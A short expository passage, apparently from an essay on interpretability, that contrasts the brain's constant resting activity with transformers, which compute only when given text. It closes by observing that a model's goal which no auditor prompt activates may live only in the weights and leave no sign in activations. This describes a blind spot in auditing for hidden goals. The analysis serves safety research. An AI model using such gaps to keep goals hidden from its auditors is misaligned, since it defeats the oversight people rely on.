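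For someone trying to interpret a model, the most important difference is that activity in a brain never stops. Loops between its regions keep it going even at rest, and neuroscientists can learn a lot by scanning a person who is doing nothing. A transformer has no such loops and computes only when it has text to process. Dehaene and Naccache think its many layers, and the text it writes and then reads back, may partly make up for the missing loops, but it still has no resting state to scan. If a model has a goal that none of an auditor's prompts activate, the goal may exist only in the weights, and the activations will contain no sign of it.
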